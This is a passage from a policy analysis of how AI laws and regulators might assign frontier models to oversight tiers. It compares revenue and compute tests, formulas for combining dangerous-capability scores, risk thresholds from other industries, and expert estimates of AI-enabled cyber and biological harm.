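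A company's size also has some connection with harm. *Legal Considerations* observes that some models may cause harm in proportion to their number of users, and a company with high revenue usually has many. This is a fair reason to look more closely at a popular chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but revenue is a poor guide to the harms these laws mainly address. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A single user with a biological weapon could cause such an incident, and so could a thief who stole the model from a small company with weak security.

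In a finding in SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests fit badly with its own standard for raising thresholds, which requires an official to aim to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. By that standard, the laboratory with $10 billion of spending and no customers belongs in an upper tier.

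Revenue is an especially bad test for models that a developer keeps to itself. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter most for a laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research and sells nothing, but such a laboratory doesn't have to send them because it has no revenue.

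On balance, size is a fair way to decide who must pay for an annual audit, but a bad way to decide whose models are checked for dangerous capabilities. California's law falls short because only large developers have to report on catastrophic risk, while those in the lower tier have to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. According to its sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to include risk assessments in its published reports, which is better. Legislators could go further by also placing a developer in the upper tier if its model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, even if the developer doesn't meet the size tests. Small companies with harmless models would still be exempt. To cover Model B, though, the capability test would also have to apply regardless of the compute threshold, and someone would have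 to be responsible for running it.

Whether to exempt small developers is a more pressing question for the bills that followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None of them would override stronger state laws, so California's tests would continue to apply alongside the federal ones. Exempting a small developer from an audit saves it money at a modest risk to everyone else. But if a similar exemption applied to the power to block models, the government couldn't block a dangerous model whose developer had too little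 revenue.

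## Formulas for combining scores

A law can combine yes-or-no tests using only "and" and "or". A regulator that has a model's actual scores can also add them, multiply them or count how many are high. With the same scores and cut-offs, different formulas can place Model B, the cyber specialist, below level 1, at level 1 or at level 3.

### Five basic rules

In the formulas below, s1 to sn are a model's scores in n areas, and w1 to wn are the areas' weights, which add up to 1.

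A weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

weighted sum = (w1 × s1) + (w2 × s2) + … + (wn × sn)

A weighted average with equal weights is the ordinary average. In any weighted average, a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another at a fixed rate, however high or low the scores are.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together:

geometric mean = s1^w1 × s2^w2 × … × sn^wn

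With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. Raising a score from 10 to 20 has the same effect as raising an equally weighted one from 40 to 80, because only the proportional change matters. High scores still offset low ones, but a score close to zero pulls the whole result down.

The maximum rule ignores every score except the highest:

maximum = max(s1, s2, …, sn)

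Setting the tier by a model's highest score assumes that its most dangerous ability determines how much oversight it needs, and that a given score means about the same danger in every area.

A counting rule asks how many areas are above a line:

level = the highest level whose cut-off at least k areas reach

A rule that assigns a system to a tier when at least k areas score above a threshold assumes that danger comes from breadth of capability, and that it doesn't matter how far a score is above the threshold. If k is 1, the rule gives the same result as the maximum rule. If k equals the number of areas, the lowest score determines the tier.

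In a sequence, a cheap test decides which models take a costly one:

tier = the lowest tier if the cheap measure is below its threshold; otherwise, the tier that the costly test indicates

A sequence assumes that the cheap test rarely clears a dangerous model.

The table applies all five to the invented models, with the usual cut-offs of 40, 60 and 80.

| Rule | Model A (even) | Model B (specialist) | Model C (large but weak) |
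|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55 (level 1) | 45 (level 1) | 30 (below 1) |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 55 (level 1) | 38.3 (below 1) | 29.8 (below 1) |
| Maximum | 55 (level 1) | 90 (level 3) | 35 (below 1) |
| Counting, at least two areas | Level 1 | Level 1 | Below 1 |
| Sequence: compute above 10^25 FLOP, then the maximum | Level 1 | Never tested | Below 1 |

Models A and C get the same level under every rule because each model's scores are equal or nearly equal. Only Model B's level depends on the rule. Under the counting rule, it reaches level 1 with an autonomy score of exactly 40, so a score of 39 would drop it below level 1 even if its cyber score stayed the same.

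A sequence is attractive because it costs less than testing every model in full. Suppose a full set of tests costs $200,000 per model and a quick screen costs $2,000. Testing 1,000 models in full would cost $200 million. If the screen clears 900 of them, the total falls to $22 million. As with a compute filter, though, a model that the screen wrongly clears never gets the full tests. Adding a cheap cyber benchmark to the compute screen would have sent Model B on to the full tests.

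### How a low score hides a high one

A rule allows compensation when a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. People who rank countries have studied compensation for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a hypothetical country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with another that scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although conditions in them are very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

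The geometric mean improves on the average for scoring countries, where high scores are good, because it gives a lower score to a country that neglects three areas out of four. On a danger scale, the same formula understates the danger of a specialist model, which is why Model B scores even lower under the geometric mean than under the average.

A regulator can partly fix this by reversing the scale. Subtracting Model B's scores from 100 gives safety scores of 80, 10, 60 and 70, with a geometric mean of 42.8. That converts back to a danger score of 57.2, which is above Model A's 55. The arithmetic mean gives Model B a danger score of 45 either way. So anyone who proposes a geometric mean also has to say whether it applies to danger or to safety.

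Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, use the safety direction. Their public dashboard combines a model's safety score, s, with its general capability, c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses w, the weight on capability. If w is above zero, a model with capability near 100 gets a score near zero, however safely it behaves.

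The dashboard also offers two ways to combine a model's responses to the same question asked in different wordings and settings. One averages them, and the other takes the least safe response to each question. Across 18 models, the stricter method lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. With cut-offs 20 points apart, this could move a model by one or two levels. The stricter method still averages the worst responses over all the questions, so one disastrous answer has a limited effect.

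Zeros cause a further problem for the geometric mean. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied it to published scores for GPT-5 in ten areas of human-like thinking. The average was 58, but the geometric mean was 16, mainly because the model scored 0 for storing long-term memories. That low result makes sense in a measure of generality, since a mind with no long-term memory is not very general. But the geometric mean is a poor fit for a danger scale, because a model that scored 90 in cyber, autonomy and AI research and 0 in biology would get 0 overall.

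The usual fix is to add a small constant to every score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) does this but warns that the result depends on the constant. With its formula, and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a constant of 0.01 would give the model with no biology a score of 29 out of 100, while a constant of 0.1 would give it 51 and move it up to level 1. A tier that depends on this choice is hard to defend, because the constant is there only to avoid a zero.

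Fourati's paper also shows that the average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, called power means:

power mean = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, the result is the average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati uses exponents from −1 to 1, which penalize weak areas. A danger scale needs exponents above 1, which give the highest score more influence, and the result approaches that score as p rises. Model B gets 52.4 when p is 2 and 64.5, or level 2, when p is 4. It reaches level 3 when p is about 12. Model A gets 55 at every exponent. A regulator could use a moderate exponent as a compromise, but would have to explain why it chose 4 instead of 3, since an exponent of 3 would put Model B just below level 2.

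Changing the weights in a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem either. Model B's other three scores average 30, so if those areas share the remaining weight equally, cyber needs half the weight to bring the model to level 2 and five-sixths to bring it to level 3. A biology specialist with the same pattern of scores would need five-sixths of the weight on biology. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, no set of weights can put both specialists at level 3.

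A formula can rule out trade-offs between scores and still give too little weight to a dangerous capability. The OECD handbook describes a method that compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each one wins. A big win on one indicator can't make up for a loss on another. Model A would beat Model B by three areas to one, even though Model B leads by 35 points in cyber, because that lead counts as a single win. The method suits comparisons in which every area matters equally, but a large lead in cyber can matter more than leads in several other areas.

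The choice of formula also changes real rankings. The handbook ranked 23 countries by technological achievement, using equal weights and three formulas. South Korea came fifth under the weighted sum, ninth under the pairwise method and sixteenth under the geometric mean.

### Watson's 13 factors

*Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) proposes a weighted sum so that governments need not rely on training compute alone. Evaluators would score an AI system from 0 to 10 on 13 factors, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

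| Factors | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Emergent capabilities; autonomy and agency | 11% |
| Algorithmic efficiency; compute used in operation; open-source availability | 9% |
| Value alignment; deceptiveness | 8% |
| Training compute; architecture and size; novel architectures and hardware | 7% |
| Distributed training | 6% |
| Training data; scaffolding and tool use | 4% |

The list covers much of what a compute threshold misses. The trouble starts when the formula adds the factors together. A system that scored 10 on emergent capabilities, autonomy and deceptiveness and 0 on everything else would get:

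(0.11 × 10) + (0.11 × 10) + (0.08 × 10) = 3.0 out of 10

A system's emergent capabilities, autonomy and deceptiveness can together add at most 3 points to its score. A harmless system could easily score higher. It would get 3.6 if it scored 10 for training compute, size, novel hardware, distributed training and open-source availability, and 0 for everything else. The zeros are artificial, because every real system uses some data and compute, but the 3-point limit applies to real systems too.

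The OECD handbook explains that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange between scores, not measures of importance. With Watson's weights of 11% for autonomy and 7% for training compute, a one-point rise in a system's autonomy score is offset by a fall of about 1.6 points in its compute score. Few regulators would accept that trade if asked about it directly.

The handbook also warns against counting the same thing twice. Training compute depends on a model's size and the amount of training data, so Watson's factors for compute, size and data all largely measure the scale of the training run. Together they carry 18% of the weight, more than either emergent capabilities or autonomy.

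A more basic problem is that the paper doesn't make clear whether a high score for value alignment means good or poor alignment. Watson describes this factor as a measure of how well a system's goals match human values, and the formula adds it to the total like the other factors. On that reading, a better-aligned system gets a higher total and presumably stricter oversight. If evaluators instead gave 10 to the worst-aligned systems, the deceptive system in the example would rise from 3.0 to 3.8. The paper also sets no cut-offs, so the score doesn't yet lead to a tier.

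A weighted formula can be more careful than this. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sorts AI agents into three tiers with:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The formula caps the tool score at 20, so the highest possible risk is 38. The middle tier begins at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5. An agent with the highest ratings for impact (10) and autonomy (5) gets at least 30, so it is in the top tier whatever tools it has. Tools can add no more than 8, so an agent can't leave the lowest tier just by having many of them. In the paper's example, an agent with 60 tools that can only read data scores 9.2, while adding up the risks would have put it near the top. The formula still lets some scores offset others, but its designers worked out beforehand which ones could decide the tier alone. In Watson's formula, no single factor can contribute more than 1.1 points out of 10.

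### Adding levels

Some schemes add levels instead of scores, which assumes that every step between levels is the same size. Levels are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. Level 3 is worse than level 2, but it could be slightly worse or a thousand times worse.

Model A is at level 1 in all four areas, so its levels add up to 4. Model B is at level 3 in one area, level 1 in another and below level 1 in the other two, which count as 0, so its levels also add up to 4. If officials numbered the levels 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, Model A would have 8 and Model B 6. If they numbered them 1, 10 and 100, Model A would have 4 and Model B 101. The ranking of the two models changes even though the evidence and the order of the levels stay the same. The maximum rule avoids this problem because Model B's highest level is above Model A's under any numbering that keeps the levels in order.

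*SkillVetBench* (2026) scores "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that people install in AI agents. It gives each skill five ordinal ratings from 0 to 3 and combines them in a weighted sum to get a score out of 10. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same formula and classifies a skill as benign below 4, suspicious from 4 and malicious from 7. A skill with the top rating for how far its damage could spread, and 0 for the other four ratings, would score 2.2 and count as benign.

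Safety engineers know a version of this problem from risk matrices, which are tables that turn a frequency level and a severity level into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, involving fuel leaks.

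A matrix that sets priority by multiplying frequency and severity levels can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency is level 1 below 10% a year and level 2 from 10% to 50%, while severity is level 2 from $1 million to $10 million and level 3 above that. An accident with a 9% yearly chance of costing $1 billion scores 1 × 3 = 3, and one with an 11% chance of costing $1.1 million scores 2 × 2 = 4. The matrix ranks the second accident higher, although its expected cost is $121,000 a year and the first accident's is $90 million.

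Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random. Regulators of frontier AI face much the same pattern, since they have to compare rare catastrophes with everyday misuse. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring system for AI failures that also multiplies likelihood by impact, but then applies an exponential function that reflects aversion to risk. This gives severe outcomes extra weight, though someone has to decide how steep the function should be.

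Even real scores need a common scale before they can be added. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks models by capability after rescaling each benchmark so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. If scores run from 20 to 80, a model with 60 gets 0.67. If another model later scores 100, the first model's rescaled score drops to 0.5. This is harmless in a ranking, but in a tier system it could move a model to a lower tier when the model itself hasn't changed, which is the same fault other relative triggers have.

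### Toh and Jain's maximum

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, applies the maximum rule to the question of who may use a model. Anyone could download a tier 1 model, which is meant for learning. Tier 2 models, for research and development, would generally require users to register. Only vetted organizations could use tier 3 models, and nobody could download them publicly. The formula is:

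T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Each term is a tier from 1 to 3. T_C stands for capability, T_A for autonomy, T_D for the consequences of failure in the field where the system is used, and T_S for the system's usage and safety.

Autonomy has its own scale from 0 to 4. A system at 0 only answers prompts, while one at 4 can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. An autonomy level of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in tier 2. T_D does the same for systems in fields such as biological design, defence and critical infrastructure.

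The usage and safety term is clearer than Watson's factor for value alignment. A developer's stated purpose sets a minimum tier, so calling a powerful model educational can't lower its tier. A model with good evidence of safety gets the widest access its tier allows. Without such evidence, it gets the narrowest access or moves up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence. Better safety therefore never leads to stricter treatment.

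Toh and Jain list training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests as measures of capability, in order of rising cost and accuracy. They say compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run can raise a model's tier but a small one can't lower it. By contrast, a sequence that begins with compute would have let Model B go untested.

However, the paper gives no rule for combining test results in biology, chemistry, cyber, persuasion and self-replication into T_C. If evaluators averaged them, Model B would get a modest capability tier despite its 90 in cyber, and taking the maximum afterwards wouldn't correct that. T_D might still raise the model's tier if officials treated hacking as a high-consequence field. A maximum rule reliably identifies specialist models only if it applies every time someone combines danger scores.

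At least one company has used the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that rates each model from 1 to 5 by its highest score on any criterion. It criticizes the company for never stating how much risk it will tolerate. A combination rule can rank models without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

### When a sum is the better rule

Adding is the right thing to do when the quantities really do add up. The expected deaths from a model's help with biological weapons and from its help with cyberattacks have a meaningful total, as long as they refer to different events. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build a threshold for cyber misuse this way. For each route to harm, they calculate:

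expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

One formula takes the harm expected with AI for each route, subtracts the harm that would happen without it, and adds up the differences. It then adjusts the total for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public online service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights may count as more.

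Within a single route, other formulas apply. If an attack needs several steps, their probabilities multiply, so a model that can't do one of them fails. If an attacker can get in by either of two methods, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). With success rates of 30% for phishing and 20% for exploiting a software flaw, that comes to 44%. If two more steps have to follow, each with a 50% chance, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. The right formula depends on how the harm happens, which a general score for cyber ability doesn't show.

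A sum of expected harms can also give almost the same result as a maximum. Suppose expected harm is one unit at a score of 0 and grows tenfold with every 20 points on the danger scale. Model A's four scores add up to about 2,200 units and Model B's to about 31,800, nearly all of it from cyber. If expected harm is instead proportional to the score, Model A has 220 units and Model B has 180. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on how steeply harm rises with ability. For catastrophic risks, a steep rise seems more plausible, because the highest levels describe attacks that a weaker model couldn't carry out.

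Nobody can yet replace this guess with good figures. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat their other numbers as illustrations, including the success rates and the adjustment for release. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biology.

The weighted sum has advantages even without such figures. It accounts for breadth, which the maximum ignores. Under the maximum rule, a model that scores 79 in every area is at level 2, while one that scores 80 in cyber and 0 elsewhere is at level 3. The second model seems unlikely to need closer oversight than the first. Averaging also reduces the effect of random errors in individual tests, which the maximum rule can amplify.

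When scores rise and fall together, different weights give similar results, so the choice of weights may matter less than critics fear. *SkillVetBench* reports that a typical profile for one kind of malicious skill scores 6.65 with the paper's weights and 6.59 with equal weights. Across large samples of AI models, a single general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, so a weighted sum should rank most models sensibly. It fails mostly on specialist models, which are few but are the most important ones to catch in a danger tier.

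*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) tries to catch such cases by scoring the actions of AI agents with a weighted sum and separately reporting how unevenly the risk is spread. With equal weights, Model B would get 45 for risk and 54 out of 100 for concentration, while Model A would get 55 and 0. When the average is low but the risk is concentrated, the framework calls for a targeted review of the areas that stand out. This warning is useful to a human reviewer but doesn't change the score, so a law that set duties by the score alone would still put Model B in the wrong tier.

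### The case for the maximum

The main reason to prefer the maximum rule for severe misuse is a strong one. Misusers pick the ability they need, so a model's weakness in other areas doesn't protect anyone. For example, Model B's weakness in biology wouldn't stop someone from using it to break into a power company's network.

Under the maximum rule, adding a test also never lowers a model's tier. With averaging, if a regulator starts testing for a fifth danger and Model B scores 0, the model's average falls from 45 to 36 and it drops below level 1, although it can do everything it could before. The maximum rule also needs no weights, and a developer can see exactly which ability put its model in a tier and what evidence might change the decision.

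This rule requires levels to be comparable across areas. If level 3 in cyber means attacks on national infrastructure and level 3 in persuasion means slightly better advertising, the rule will put a harmless model in the top tier. Companies can reduce this problem by tying all their levels to one definition of severe harm, as OpenAI does. Each added area also makes a model more likely to land in a high tier, rightly or by mistake. The rule also doesn't account for skills that are dangerous only in combination.

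A common compromise is to use a composite score but add gates, which are limits that other scores cannot offset. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends gates and would report composite scores only as secondary summaries. For danger tiers, this compromise often gives the same result as the maximum rule. If a model's tier must be at least as high as its highest score, a weighted average cannot affect the tier, because an average never exceeds the highest score.

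The average affects a model's level only if some levels have no gate. If only level 3 has a gate, Model B's cyber score of 90 would put it at level 3. A model that scores 70 in cyber and 20 in each of the other three areas would average 32.5 and stay below level 1, even though its cyber score is well into level 2.

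## Choosing weights and cut-offs when measurements are noisy

A weighted average needs weights, and even the maximum rule needs cut-offs. Both are harder to choose because test scores are noisy. A model that scores 58 today might score 63 on the same test tomorrow, and experts' estimates of how much harm either score implies vary far more widely.

### Where weights come from

Model B averages 45 with equal weights. Its average would rise to 60 if cyber had 50% of the total weight, and to 80 if cyber had 83%. If panel members' preferred weights for cyber ranged from 25% to 50%, they would disagree about whether Model B belongs in level 1 or level 2.

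The most direct way to get weights is to ask experts, but their answers are hard to check. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists to make a similar judgement about how much AI would help with a ransomware attack. They then checked whether experts gave wider uncertainty ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. An outlier may be right, but stated confidence did not reliably show which experts were right.

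Statistical methods can set the weights without asking anyone for a judgment. Factor analysis, which researchers use to look for general ability in benchmark scores, gives the most weight to tests whose results rise and fall with all the others. That suits an index of general capability, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed for a danger tier, because a test of a rare and dangerous skill won't rise and fall with the rest and so gets little weight. A statistician could instead fit the weights to a record of past harm, but no such record exists for the worst dangers.

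Equal weights are easy to explain and look neutral, but whoever draws up the list of areas still decides how much each subject counts. If a regulator splits cyber into finding flaws and exploiting them, cyber's share of the total weight rises from a quarter to two-fifths. If Model B scores 90 on both, its average rises from 45 to 54.

The remaining option is to weight each area by the expected harm from one more point of ability. Only this option ties the weights directly to danger, and it puts biology and cyber in the same unit, such as expected deaths. But harm per point is unlikely to be constant. If harm grows tenfold with every 20 points, a point gained at a score of 80 adds a thousand times as much harm as a point gained at 20, so no fixed weight is right for both.

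### Counting one skill twice

Splitting cyber in two is reasonable if the two tests measure different skills. If they measure the same skill, the average counts it twice, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. For example, a second biology test on which Model B again scored 20 would lower its average from 45 to 40, although nobody would have learned anything new about the model.

AI tests are prone to this because abilities tend to be correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, gives the example that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Most risk models still treat such abilities as independent. Accounting for the correlations is laborious because someone has to estimate how each pair of inputs is related, and there are 10 pairs with five inputs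 and 45 with ten.

The simplest fix is to combine the tests within each area before combining the areas, so that cyber keeps its quarter share no matter how many cyber tests there are. If two tests measure the same skill, averaging them is right because it cancels some of the random error. If they measure different skills, such as phishing and finding software flaws, an attacker may need only one, so the higher score is the better summary.

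### Working back from tolerable harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose deriving cut-offs from harm, which avoids arbitrary choices such as picking 60 because it is a round number. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given amount of harm may become. It then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm. The level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit becomes the capability threshold, where the developer has to add safeguards.

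Other industries already have risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. The overall level of risk hardly changed, but the old limits worked like a maximum rule and the new one is a sum. A launch with a debris risk of 40 in a million and no other risk would have failed under the separate limits but would pass under the total. Adding the risks makes sense because all three are measured in the same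 unit.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise AI companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds. Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data from past incidents, the worst events are rare, and information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points. A strict risk threshold would also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. Capability test results are much less uncertain. Risk estimates should therefore inform both capability thresholds and decisions without determining either, and should carry more weight as they improve.

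There is also no agreed level of tolerable risk to copy. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

The advice seems right for now, but Murray and colleagues point out that a company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

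### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Researchers have begun to produce the missing estimates, starting with cyber risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a preliminary demonstration in which experts translated scores on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, into probabilities for a risk model.

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, for attacks ranging from phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The models follow the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Experts estimate each number independently, discuss their answers, then estimate again, giving a range as well as a best guess. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to find the spread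 of the total damage per year.

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised expected yearly losses, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the others, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented personas. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups covered, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found that simulated experts stayed close to human experts on probabilities but diverged on quantities. In that study, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases for the more capable AI models, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human figures. Multiplying the estimates together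 enlarges such gaps, and in the ransomware scenario the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates also grew less certain as AI ability rose, which is when a regulator most needs them. In the top setting, the AI could do every task in two benchmarks, including Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to completing every Cybench task within months, so the method already needs harder tests.

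Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cyber losses if it were open to the public online. Most of their inputs are illustrative, and the uncertainty in their baseline for world cybercrime alone would put the figure anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

About 73% of the estimated total comes from phishing and other common attacks, and the calculation does not account for defenders using AI against them. If better defences prevented all of these attacks, about $18 billion would remain, still far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. That figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which refers to a single incident, whereas their total covers a year of mostly small ones. The estimate is a reason to worry about unrestricted access to such a model,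 but it is too rough to use for setting a cut-off.

Cut-offs are harder to set for biology because there are almost no attacks to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A regulator who would accept a rise of at most half a percentage point would therefore have to set the biology cut-off below the virologists' score. Safeguards could make a higher cut-off acceptable. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and screening of orders for synthetic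 DNA.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Forecasters in the earlier study were too slow to expect high test scores from AI, but those who predicted the results of a later trial overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. In that trial, Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, against 6.6% of those with just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the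 much stronger ones on sale now.

The forecasts show how loosely experts connect a measured skill to a risk. Before the results came in, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Learning the results lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%.

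*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests using Bayesian networks, which start from experts' estimates and revise them as evidence arrives. That could work well for common cybercrime, but Jackson and colleagues warn that for catastrophes there are no outcomes to validate a risk model against. They add that a model covering only some routes to harm tends to give a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety threshold may need an upper bound.

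### What each mistake costs

A regulator can't wait for precise estimates, but it can choose a cut-off that allows for uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need a certain duty. Applying the duty risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Not applying it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The duty is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

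apply the duty when p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for approval decisions in factories.

Each duty should have its own cut-off. Filing a report takes little work, so a miss might be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at 0.1%. Wrongly blocking the release of a useful model does much more harm. If a miss is only four times as bad as that, the cut-off is 20%. The developer of a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then have to file the report but could still release the model. The formula also applies only if the duty prevents all the harm from a miss. If it would prevent only half, only that half counts, and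 a 5% cut-off rises to 9.5%.

Tests give only indirect evidence of p, the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and 2% of the models tested are dangerous. A flagged model then has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a 0.4% chance. If the duty applies when p is above 5%, the regulator can follow the test result. But if 30% of the models tested are dangerous, an unflagged model still has an 8% chance of being dangerous, so the duty should apply to it too. A clean result on a mediocre test is therefore weak grounds for exempting a model that people already had good reason to suspect.

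### How combining tests changes the errors

Suppose a regulator has two such tests whose errors are unrelated. Acting on a flag from either test catches more dangerous models, while requiring flags from both wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. The same trade-off applies to laws that join their conditions with "or" or "and".

The table shows the size of both effects and the weighted total of mistakes per 1,000 models, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 19.

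| Rule | Dangerous models detected | Harmless models flagged | Cost if 1% are dangerous | Cost if 2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 5% | 88 | 125 |
| Either test | 96% | 9.75% | 104 | 111 |
| Both tests | 64% | 0.25% | 71 | 139 |

Requiring both flags gives the lowest expected loss when 1% of models are dangerous, and accepting either flag gives the lowest when 2% are. This is because a model flagged by only one of the two tests has a 3.3% chance of being dangerous in the first case and 6.4% in the second, and the cut-off is 5%. So the choice between "and" and "or" depends on how common the danger is as well as on how harmful it is to miss. If a miss were much more harmful, accepting either flag would be best in both cases.

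Real tests often make the same errors. If both miss a model because of weak elicitation, the second test adds nothing. If two tests always agree, either rule gives the same 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as a single test.

The maximum rule resembles "either" with one test for each area, so every added area is another chance for a false alarm. Model A's true score is 55 in all four areas, five points short of level 2. Suppose measured scores vary around the true ones in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score then has a 16% chance of passing 60, and the chance that at least one does is:

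1 − 0.84^4 ≈ 50%

Chance alone would therefore put Model A in level 2 about half the time. The average of its four scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and would pass 60 only 2% of the time. The same error hardly affects Model B's level, because its cyber score is 10 points above the level 3 cut-off. The maximum rule would still put it in level 3 about 98% of the time.

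### Margins, bounds and repeated tests

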